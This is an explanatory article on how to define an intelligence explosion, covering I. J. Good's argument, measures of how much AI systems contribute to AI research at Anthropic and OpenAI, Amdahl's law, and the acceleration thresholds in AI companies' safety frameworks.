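# Defining an intelligence explosion by how far AI systems drive their own progress

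## What an intelligence explosion is and how AI progress is made

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems contribute so much to AI development that progress accelerates sharply. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s, when no machine could contribute much to its own design. AI companies now delegate most of their coding and some of their research to AI systems, so what would count as an intelligence explosion has become a practical question.

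### Good's argument

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument does not depend on it, because the argument only concerns what would happen if such a machine were built.

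Good's conclusion does not necessarily follow. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good tacitly assumed a chain of systems, each better than the last at building its successor. But the gains can shrink until progress levels off. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 40% better than itself, that successor manages a 20% improvement, the next 10%, and the gains keep halving. Every machine is better than its designer, but none gets much past twice the level of the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reject Good's "unquestionably" for this kind of reason. They argue that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input slows the process.

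Good also did not specify how fast an intelligence explosion would be. He came closest to giving a figure in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), which predicts "giant strides every month" in problems such as those of medicine. A note there explains that "explosive" means far faster than any science has ever advanced, but it gives no rate that anyone could check.

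He also said little about whose work would drive the change. His argument starts from a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything, so it skips the stage AI companies are in now, when people and machines share the research. The 1962 essay considers a possible ceiling on machine intelligence and treats one as unlikely, but it doesn't say how far or how long the growth would continue.

Good wrote about intelligence, but there is no agreed scale for measuring it beyond human ability. Recent mathematical models often use efficiency instead, meaning how many AI workers a fixed stock of chips can run. Ord observes that such a model describes a "labour explosion", because it increases the number of workers without making them more intelligent.

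### Related terms

*Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems help build better successors, which then help build even better ones. This process could lead to an intelligence explosion or to a modest speed-up that fades. *Superintelligence* is a level of ability far above the best human minds in nearly every field, which AI might reach through an explosion or gradually. The novelist Vernor Vinge used the phrase *technological singularity* in 1993 to mean a turning point in human affairs after which old models of the world no longer hold. An intelligence explosion is an event within AI development that might bring about such a turning point.

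In practice, people use the terms less consistently. Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gathered quotations from nearly thirty publications since 1965 and found that most of the terms in them never caught on beyond the work that coined them. "Recursive self-improvement" did catch on, but with several meanings. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in a note that some people apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to its own improvement, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and some only to fully autonomous growth. The AI company Anthropic uses the last meaning in *When AI builds itself*, as does much of the press. For example, Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, tells readers of the news site Axios that the phrase means a model building better versions of itself "without human guidance".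 But Ord applies it even where humans still do almost all the work. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an AI company and disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there.

### Where AI progress comes from

A company that builds a leading AI model uses computing power, algorithms, data and labour. The computing power, or *compute*, comes from chips. The company uses some of it for *training*, the long calculation that adjusts a model to its data, and some for *inference*, which means running the finished model. Algorithms determine how much the model gains from each unit of compute. Data includes text from the internet, demonstrations by human experts and, increasingly, problems with checkable answers for the model to practise on. Researchers and engineers supply the labour.

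They also need experiments, which use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experimental work that did not directly shape a released model.

Most of these inputs have been growing at once. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models is growing fivefold a year, and the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. In figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff numbers at the leading companies rose two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Growth like this would produce rapid progress even if AI systems did none of the work of developing their successors, so rapid progress alone is poor evidence of an intelligence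 explosion.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes *software progress* as improvements in algorithms, data quality and training techniques that let a model reach the same capability with less computation. The term excludes gains from more or better chips. Researchers measure software progress by fixing a level of capability and estimating how much training compute a company needs to reach it. In a simple case from Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on the basic task of predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Estimates that try to cover more of the process range from about three times a year for the main phase of training to ten times a year for all the methods together.

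Researchers often combine the two sources of growth in a single quantity, which Epoch AI defines as follows:

*effective compute = training compute × compute efficiency gain*

Suppose a company trains this year's model with 4 times the compute of last year's, and its methods have become 3 times as efficient. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12, which means the company would have needed 12 times last year's compute to build an equally capable model with last year's methods. If the company had bought no new chips, effective compute would have only tripled. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, where the stock of chips stays roughly constant, all the acceleration would have to come from more efficient methods.

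Equal steps in capability have needed equal multiples of effective compute, so a twelvefold rise does not make a model twelve times as capable. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that each jump of the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken about a thousandfold increase. At that rate, a twelvefold increase produces a little over a third of such a jump.

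Multiplying the two factors is also a simplification, because some software improvements bring large gains only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which helps a lot when training compute is plentiful but rather little when it is scarce. Part of the factor of 3 may therefore depend on the factor of 4, and if a company stopped adding chips, its software progress might slow too.

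### One development cycle

A single improvement illustrates where AI systems can contribute to AI development. A researcher might suspect that a model would learn faster without the low-quality pages in its training data.

The cycle starts with an **idea**. Anthropic, which uses its own Claude models heavily in research, reports that they are still much worse than people at judging which goals to pursue. They do better at generating ideas for a problem that someone else has chosen. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They devised every experiment and closed 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

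The next step is to write the **code** for the data filter and connect it to the training software, which Claude now usually does at Anthropic. An automated reviewer then checks each proposed change. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's public website.

In the **experiment**, the team trains one small model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, then compares them. An AI system can launch the runs, read the results and try a variant without waiting for anyone. Anthropic regularly tests a similar skill by having a model speed up a small AI system's training code. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. However, the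 test has a fixed goal and a clear score, which real research questions often lack. Small experiments can also mislead, because a filter that helps a small model may not help a large one.

If the filter passes, it goes into the next full **training run**, which can last three months or more. Better ideas do not shorten a run already under way, but AI systems can keep it from breaking down. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to trace the fault to an obscure debugging setting, which would have taken an engineer two or three days.

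In **evaluation**, the next step, staff test what the new model can do and whether it behaves dangerously. In a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, OpenAI says it uses AI agents in evaluation and in training and securing future models.

The last step is **deployment**, when the company releases the model to customers and to its own staff. AI can do engineering work here too. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's customer-facing software a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. Internal deployment matters more for an intelligence explosion, because it puts the new model to work on its own successor. Ord calls the time needed for one pass through this loop the *generation time*.

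The company also scales up throughout the cycle, buying chips, securing power and building data centres so that the next training run can be larger. AI already helps engineers design chips, and revenue from deployed models helps pay for them, but a new chip factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat chip design and chip production as feedback loops separate from the software one.

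The slow stages limit how much the fast ones can speed up the cycle. If a cycle takes ten months, two of them spent on coding, then AI that codes ten times faster saves 1.8 months, and the company completes the cycle only about 1.2 times as fast. The Anthropic figures are for particular tasks, and none of them measures the speed of the whole cycle.

### Four questions inside one phrase

Chan and colleagues want governments to collect data from AI companies that would help detect the start of an intelligence explosion. In an endnote to that recommendation, they concede that it is "tricky" to define the term precisely in a way an observer could check, and they leave this to future work. One difficulty is that a phrase such as "AI advances largely driven by AI systems" combines four questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

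AI progress could count as "largely driven" by AI systems if they write nearly all the code while people choose every research direction, or if they choose the directions too. It depends on whether one counts hours, lines of code or decisions.

AI could do all of a company's research without speeding up progress, if ideas had become harder to find. Davidson and colleagues call any particular speed threshold "fairly arbitrary" and decline to set one. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which is possible in a mathematical model but not in a real data centre.

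Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ on whether the gains must feed back into further progress. Replacing researchers with AI might triple the pace of progress once and then leave it steady. Davidson and colleagues would count a large enough jump of that kind as an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues would not, at least where software alone drives it, because they require acceleration that AI systems can sustain without more people or chips. Better measurement would not settle this disagreement, because it is about the concept itself.

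Of the activities that could count toward an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues focus on software, because an improved model can be used in further research almost immediately. A definition that also included chip factories, or the revenue that pays for them, would cover slower explosions, and an observer would have to look for them well outside the AI companies.

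## Defining an intelligence explosion by who does the work

On one definition, an intelligence explosion begins when AI systems do most or all of the work of building AI. Good's argument started from a machine designing its own successor. Other technologies have also fed back into their own improvement, since better computer chips run better chip-design tools. More recently, Chan and colleagues have argued that an AI-driven explosion may differ in how much of the work AI would take over. As AI systems replace people in more of the research process, each improvement in AI speeds up a larger part of that process.

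A company can measure AI's share of the work by counting tasks, hours or lines of code, but it is much harder to tell whether AI was responsible for most of the progress. Anthropic and OpenAI published counts of this kind in 2026, and in some of them AI's share was already well over half.

### Systems that build their own successors

The strictest version of the definition requires AI to do all the work. In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's arm for research on the wider effects of AI, published *When AI builds itself*, which describes the end point as a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The institute says that Anthropic has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

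A month earlier, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who heads the institute and co-wrote that essay, had forecast much the same event in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). He called it "no-human-involved AI R&D" (research and development), meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. He gave it a probability of at least 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% for 2027, and did not expect it in 2026. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he described a system that a person could tell to make a better version of itself and that would need no further help.

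The forecast depends on how much of AI research is routine. Clark thinks that radical ideas such as the transformer are rare, and that between them researchers mainly take a working system, make part of it larger, find out what breaks and fix it. AI systems had become very good at parts of this routine. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a system can reproduce the results of a published paper from the paper's code and data. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

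AI did less well on a test that more closely resembles building a successor. In PostTrainBench, an AI agent trains a small open model further to raise its score on a benchmark. In April 2026 the best agents brought these models to an average of 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions human researchers had trained. Newer models have come out since. Clark concluded at the time that AI could automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but that nobody yet knew how much of the research it could do. This is why his figure for 2027 is only 30%. If the event has not happened by the end of 2028, he expects that current methods will turn out to lack something people have to invent.

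Clark asks whether a system *could* build its successor, so even this strict criterion leaves open whether a company lets it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. If OpenAI kept those decisions with people for safety reasons, its AI development would always involve humans, even after its systems could do the work without them. OpenAI could then meet a criterion based on capability but not one based on practice.

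The size of the successor matters too. Clark expects an AI system to train a small successor before it can train a leading one, because leading models are expensive and take a lot of human effort. A loose reading of the criterion would count the small model.

A more serious problem is that the criterion does not include speed. An AI system might work alone for a year and produce a successor 1% better than itself. That would satisfy the criterion, but hardly anyone would call it an explosion. Progress could also be extremely fast while people still choose the direction. Anthropic describes one such future, in which AI does most of the development work, people set goals and judge results, and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks this is probably where things are heading.

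Clark himself told Axios that an intelligence explosion is when AI systems suddenly start improving at blinding speed, which defines it by pace rather than by who does the work. On that view, AI systems building their successors is a likely cause of an explosion, and the explosion is the acceleration that may follow.

### What AI companies have measured

No company reports full autonomy, so the published figures describe partial automation. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an estimate, on a scale from Epoch AI, of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, gives the main results. The table compares them with earlier figures from Anthropic and with figures from OpenAI.

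| Figure | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | Lines merged into Anthropic's production code that the company can attribute to Claude | May 2026 | Anthropic |
| 8 times | Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, relative to 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| 26%, up from 1% in March | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development work that Claude "leads" | August 2026 | KSL |
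| Over 90% | Share of Anthropic's research work on which Claude collaborates with people | August 2026 | KSL |
| 3.1 | Eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation | Mid-August 2026 | OpenAI |

Merging code means accepting it into the shared codebase. Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code that never reach production. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because it misses some of Claude's work and because automatic code generators, rather than people, produce some of the remaining lines. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code.

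The eightfold figure is less reliable. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021–2025 in another. The difference may be small, since output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024, but output began to climb during 2025. More importantly, lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The 26% figure comes closest to measuring who does the research. Chan and colleagues describe it as work that AI completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1% in five months, which is very fast. But "leads" still means less than full autonomy, which Anthropic says Claude had not reached in any part of the work it measured. The 26% and 90% figures are both shares of the same company's work in the same month, so the result depends heavily on how the measure is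 worded.

OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 days of agent time to each day of human time means that agents account for 3.1 ÷ 4.1, or about 76%, of the hours worked. As recently as May 2026, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. However, an hour of agent time may achieve less than an hour of a researcher's time, and a researcher can start several agents on a task that one agent would have finished.

By its own measurements, OpenAI has also met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research problems, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents still need a good deal of direction. Over the previous six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

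### Why a share of work is not a share of progress

When work takes less effort, people ask for more of it, including work that was not worth doing before. Anthropic reports that its staff now use Claude to build exploratory tools and clean up old code, work that otherwise would not have been done. This work may well be useful, but engineers had previously chosen not to do it.

This can make the two shares very different. Suppose a team writes 100 programs a month by hand, and AI then lets it add 900 more, each worth a tenth as much as one of the originals. AI now writes 90% of the programs, but the value of the team's output has less than doubled, from 100 to 190. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers a similar guess that engineers at real companies would probably become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because so much of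 the additional code would have very low value. The code in Anthropic's 80% figure passed the company's checks for production, however, so it is unlikely to be worthless.

AI also changes which tasks get done, and a comment on the Redwood Research blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure for this reason. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a list of research activities, modelled on a long-standing system for classifying jobs. OpenAI used this list to sort its agents' output. In January 2026 most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were doing more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring experiments as they ran. Some of that may replace work that people used to do, and some may be new, so a rising AI share doesn't necessarily mean that people are doing less.

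The third difficulty is that slow steps limit the whole process, as in the ten-month development cycle described earlier. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If *p* is the share of research time that goes on the work AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that work becomes, then

*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)*

Suppose that coding takes 40% of research time, and the other 60% goes on choosing questions, reading results and discussing what to do next. If AI makes coding ten times faster, a project that used to take 100 hours takes 60 + 4 = 64 hours, so research speeds up by a factor of 1.56. If AI writes all the code instantly, the project still takes 60 hours, and research speeds up by a factor of 100 ÷ 60, or 1.67, which is the most that faster coding alone can achieve.

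Something like this is already happening at Anthropic. As Claude produced more code, human code review became a new bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with its figures on agent use.

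The same reasoning makes the eightfold rise in code look odd. Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all accept his assumptions, points out that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the total output of code only up to a limit. If coding took 40% of engineers' time, that limit is 1.67 times the old output. Faster coding alone could produce an eightfold rise only if coding had taken at least seven-eighths of their time. It is more likely that AI sped up other work too, or that engineers now put less thought and review into each line. If engineers are taking less care, eight times the code could mean much less than eight times the useful work.

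The formula assumes that every project needs the different kinds of work in fixed proportions, which may be too strict. A researcher who can get code written almost instantly might run ten rough experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run. That would replace slow human thought with fast AI work, and research could speed up by more than 1.67 times if there were enough computing power for the extra experiments. Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will hold back progress. The 1.67 figure is therefore the limit if the proportions of work stay fixed, rather than a prediction.

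Amdahl's law also provides the best argument for caring about full automation. If AI makes half of the work instantaneous, research can go at most twice as fast. The limit is 10 times as fast at 90% and 100 times at 99%, and at 100% human labour no longer sets a limit. Anthropic expects that the pace would then depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly AI systems found ways to use it more efficiently. A definition that requires AI to do *all* the work therefore identifies a change in what limits progress, and no comparable change happens when the share passes 50%.

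### Three readings of "largely driven"

The softer phrase "largely driven" by AI systems could mean that AI does most of the tasks, that it makes most of the decisions, or that most of the progress would not happen without it.

The share of tasks is the easiest to measure, but the result depends on the unit. In mid-2026, AI passed the halfway mark at Anthropic by lines of code and at OpenAI by hours of running time, but not at Anthropic by the share of work it led. No unit is obviously better than the others, and each has the problems of low-value work and changing tasks. Task shares are still useful for following one company over time. If Anthropic keeps the same method, a rise from 1% to 26% is good evidence that its researchers work very differently than they did in March, though it doesn't measure how much faster they make progress.

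AI's share of the work is smaller when measured by decisions. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced in August 2026, and people set the priorities at both companies.

AI has been improving at smaller decisions. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model in 51% of cases, and those of the best April 2026 model in 64%. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

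It is also unclear how to count decisions. A large project involves thousands of small choices about settings and a few choices about what to build, so a plain count would give the small ones nearly all the weight. Some decisions are also shared. If an AI system proposes ten experiments and a researcher picks one, both contributed to the choice.

People who take the decision reading tend to think that choosing what to work on matters most in research. On this view, an AI system that carries out other people's plans is a capable assistant, and AI progress remains human-driven however much work the system does. Anthropic answers that most progress consists of small steps that don't need brilliant choices. It adds that even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, each person can now direct far more work than before. This is a good argument that progress can speed up while people remain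 in charge, but it doesn't show that AI would then be driving the progress under the decision reading.

The third reading asks how much slower AI progress would be without AI's help. This can be put as a formula, which doesn't come from Anthropic, Chan and colleagues or any other source but is simple arithmetic. Let *m* be the current pace of AI progress divided by the pace there would be without AI. If the pace without AI is 1, the current pace is *m*, and taking AI away would lose *m* − 1. As a share of current progress, the loss is

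*AI's share = (m − 1) ÷ m = 1 − 1/m*

| Pace relative to no AI (*m*) | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of current progress lost without AI | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 90% |

If "largely" means more than half, AI progress is largely driven by AI when *m* is above 2. A company whose AI systems write 90% of its code but speed up its progress by only 25% falls well short, because only 20% of its progress depends on them. But if AI does only 5% of a company's tasks, and those include finding better training methods that its staff would not have found and that triple its rate of progress, then two-thirds of its progress depends on AI.

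A value above 2 may require a much larger speedup in human work, because computing power and other inputs do not grow along with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double.

We also can't infer *m* directly from how much a company has sped up over time. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR put Anthropic's pace in October 2026 at about twice that of a year earlier. But AI was already helping a year earlier, which would raise *m* above 2, while any growth in staff and computing power since then would lower it.

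The value of *m* also depends on how one imagines taking AI away. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they had last written code themselves about five months earlier. If the AI tools vanished overnight, staff like this would need time to get back into practice, and progress might be slower than if the tools had never existed. A fairer comparison is with a company that never had the tools and had hired and organised itself accordingly. No such company exists, so *m* has to be estimated.

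The shares in this reading can also add up to more than 100%, because the same progress can depend on several inputs. If *m* is 2, half of the progress depends on AI. But if progress would stop without human researchers, all of it depends on them, and the same is true of chips. "AI progress is largely driven by AI" and "AI progress is largely driven by people" can therefore both be true, so passing the threshold would not show that people had become unimportant.

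This reading fits the idea of an intelligence explosion best of the three, because it is about progress rather than activity. It still doesn't require progress to keep accelerating, since *m* could rise to 3 and stay there for ten years.

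## Defining an intelligence explosion by the speed of progress

An intelligence explosion can also be defined by how much calendar time a given amount of progress takes. On this view, the share of a company's code that AI writes matters less than whether the company needs two years or two months to make two years' worth of progress.

Chan and colleagues use this criterion when they describe compressing years of advances into months or less. They measure the speedup against the time those advances would otherwise have taken, and contrast it with the last few years, when progress was rapid but mostly steady.

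### How fast is "years into months"?

The phrase covers a wide range of speeds. Fitting two years of advances into eleven months requires slightly more than doubling the pace, while fitting five years into one month requires a sixtyfold increase. In an example from Chan and colleagues, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if AI did all AI research, their estimates of the returns to that research held up, and no other bottleneck appeared. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

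In a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and colleagues call any exact speed "fairly arbitrary". They have good reason to, because nothing special happens to an AI company when its pace goes from 4.9 to 5 times normal. Someone has to choose the threshold, but a round number can still be useful, as it is for a speed limit.

The speed also has to last. A company that works at ten times its normal pace for one week makes ten weeks of progress, which is too little to call an explosion. To make two years of progress at five times its normal pace, it has to sustain that pace for almost five months.

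The change might also come suddenly or slowly. Davidson and colleagues suggest timing the shift from human-driven to AI-driven research by comparing the effects of 1% more AI labour and 1% more human labour on the pace of progress. The shift begins when the extra AI labour has a tenth as much effect as the extra human labour, and ends when it has nine-tenths as much. They think the shift could take from months to decades, and that the pace could rise twofold or a hundredfold along the way. If a hundredfold rise took thirty years, the pace would increase by only about 17% a year. A definition based only on the final pace would count this as an explosion, although nobody living through it would notice a sudden break.

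### Numerical thresholds

AI companies have written more specific thresholds into their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they plan to take as their models become more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one for the acceleration of machine-learning research.

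*AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, uses a related measure, the "AI R&D progress multiplier", to track a fictional AI company. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier eventually reaches about 50, or roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week.

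| Threshold or measure | Baseline | Factor | Required duration | Must AI be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Both the rate the company would expect and its fastest extended rate without significant AI contributions, over at least three model generations | 2 | None given | It must be plausible that AI is a substantial cause |
| OpenAI, High | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | None; as useful as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | None given | Yes |
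| OpenAI, Critical (speed test) | Time that equivalent progress took in 2024 | 5 | Several months | Yes |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | "Historical rates" | None; progress must accelerate "substantially" | None given | Yes |
| *AI 2027* multiplier | The same company's algorithmic progress without AI | Any value, since it is a scale | Not applicable | Yes, by definition |

All three companies also have a threshold based on what research work AI can do. Anthropic's is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. OpenAI's Critical level also applies if the company has a superhuman research-scientist agent. OpenAI treats such an agent as an early sign and the fivefold speed-up as a late one. Google has a separate level for AI that can, at about the same cost, do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities.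 It recommends stronger security at that level than for acceleration alone.

Anthropic's factor of 2 is the lowest number in the table. A company that met it exactly would make two years of progress in one year, which is longer than "months or less". Anthropic also counts a doubling that it *expects*, so it could declare the threshold met before its results showed any speed-up. It said in November 2026 that it might meet the threshold imminently, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic already has.

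OpenAI's factor of 5 fits the compression definition better. The company's example is a jump like the one from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, in four weeks. At that rate, it would make about three such jumps in three months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, points out that OpenAI doesn't define a "generational improvement", explain how to compare releases, or say how long "several months" is. It also argues that the threshold is too permissive. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would have made two and a half years of progress at its 2024 pace before the speed test was met. The early sign is supposed to prevent this, though it depends on recognising a superhuman research scientist. The thresholds may change, since OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would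 revise the framework.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Google gives no number for what counts as significant, so outsiders can't tell how much acceleration would have changed that finding. But this also lets Google weigh all its evidence instead of relying on one imperfect measure.

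### Two times what?

These factors don't all multiply the same thing. Anthropic's applies to AI capabilities as a whole, which improve through both more chips and better software. The *AI 2027* multiplier leaves out gains from more chips, so the two values aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic gives an example that can be used to convert between them. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a company progressing at double the normal rate has to increase it 81-fold in one year.

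If training compute still only triples, software has to supply the remaining factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three normal years of software progress in one year. Doubling the overall pace therefore requires a software multiplier of 3. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's factor of 5 would require a software multiplier of 9. More generally, if *F* is the factor for overall progress and *s* is the share of normal progress that comes from software, then

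*software multiplier = 1 + (F − 1) ÷ s*

In Anthropic's example, *s* is one half. If software normally supplied a third of progress instead, doubling the overall pace would require a software multiplier of 4.

Labour has to speed up by even more, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally, so software progress grows with the square root of labour when compute doesn't change. Tripling software progress then takes nine times the labour. Allowing for some uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure, and Cotra settles on a very uncertain tenfold increase for Anthropic today. Staff there informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

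That is well above Redwood Research's fivefold guess for a doubling of progress. Cotra's tenfold figure describes researchers who get ten days' work done each day. That is more than a staff ten times as large would achieve, because people have to coordinate and often can't divide the work. A company could therefore truthfully report that its researchers work ten times as fast, its software improves three times as fast and its AI progresses twice as fast.

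### Straight lines and steepening curves

Whether progress is accelerating depends on the unit used to measure it, even when the data is good. The table uses the example of an imaginary company whose effective compute doubles every year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute (year 0 = 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Amount added during the year | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
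| Doublings so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Doublings added during the year | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On a linear scale, the company adds twice as much each year as the year before, so its chart curves steeply upwards. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same distance, the chart is a straight line and the company progresses at a constant rate. If "twice the rate of progress" referred to the linear scale, the company would meet the threshold every year without changing how it works.

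Progress can speed up on one scale while slowing down on the other. Suppose effective compute grows from 1 to 4, 12, 24 and 40 in successive years. The amounts added each year are 3, 8, 12 and 16, so progress is speeding up on the plain scale. But the growth factors are 4, 3, 2 and about 1.7, so it is slowing down on the logarithmic scale.

Most researchers use the logarithmic scale for effective compute, because each equal step in capability has required multiplying effective compute by the same factor. Davidson and colleagues say that progress accelerates when each capability step, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the last. For that to happen, effective compute has to grow faster than exponentially, so that its line bends upwards even on a logarithmic chart. The steady doubling in the table is only exponential, so it doesn't count as acceleration. Using the logarithmic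 scale is reasonable, but the past relationship between compute and capability might not continue.

Anthropic reduces the problem by defining the doubled rate in terms of time, asking whether one year now brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. Any scale that ranks models in the same order gives the same answer, provided one knows where two baseline years would have led. But nobody observes those two years, so their result has to be estimated by extending the old trend, and that estimate depends on the scale. In Anthropic's example, a trend that is straight on a logarithmic scale reaches 81 times the starting level in two years, while one that is straight on a linear scale adds 8 each year and reaches only 17.

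OpenAI's test is difficult to apply for a different reason. It compares a jump made now with one made in 2024 from a much lower starting point, and judging whether the two are the same size requires a scale on which equal distances represent equal progress at every level.

### Three yardsticks

Effective compute is the easiest measure to connect with causes, because it separates growth in chips from growth in software. A company that knows both can calculate how much each contributed to a speed-up, but outsiders usually can't because they don't know the company's methods. The measure also fails if a new method allows a model to do something that no amount of compute could have achieved with the old methods, because the efficiency gain then has no finite value. And a government can't infer from an 81-fold increase in effective compute what the resulting model can do.

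The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures results instead. It combines many benchmarks into one score with a statistical model in which a system's success on a benchmark depends on the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty. A gain of 10 points is meant to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. If a company's best models gained 10 points one year and 20 the next, its rate of progress in ECI points would have doubled.

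That makes the index convenient for speed thresholds, and the published part of METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled uses an internal version of it. But equal gains on benchmarks may not require equal amounts of research or have equal effects on the world. The index also needs a steady supply of hard new benchmarks, because the strongest models soon get nearly everything right on the old ones. The scores are supposed to follow the logarithm of effective compute, so each measure can be used to check the other. If ECI scores suddenly rose faster while effective compute stayed on its old trend, the index might have changed, or the estimate of effective compute might have missed an improvement.

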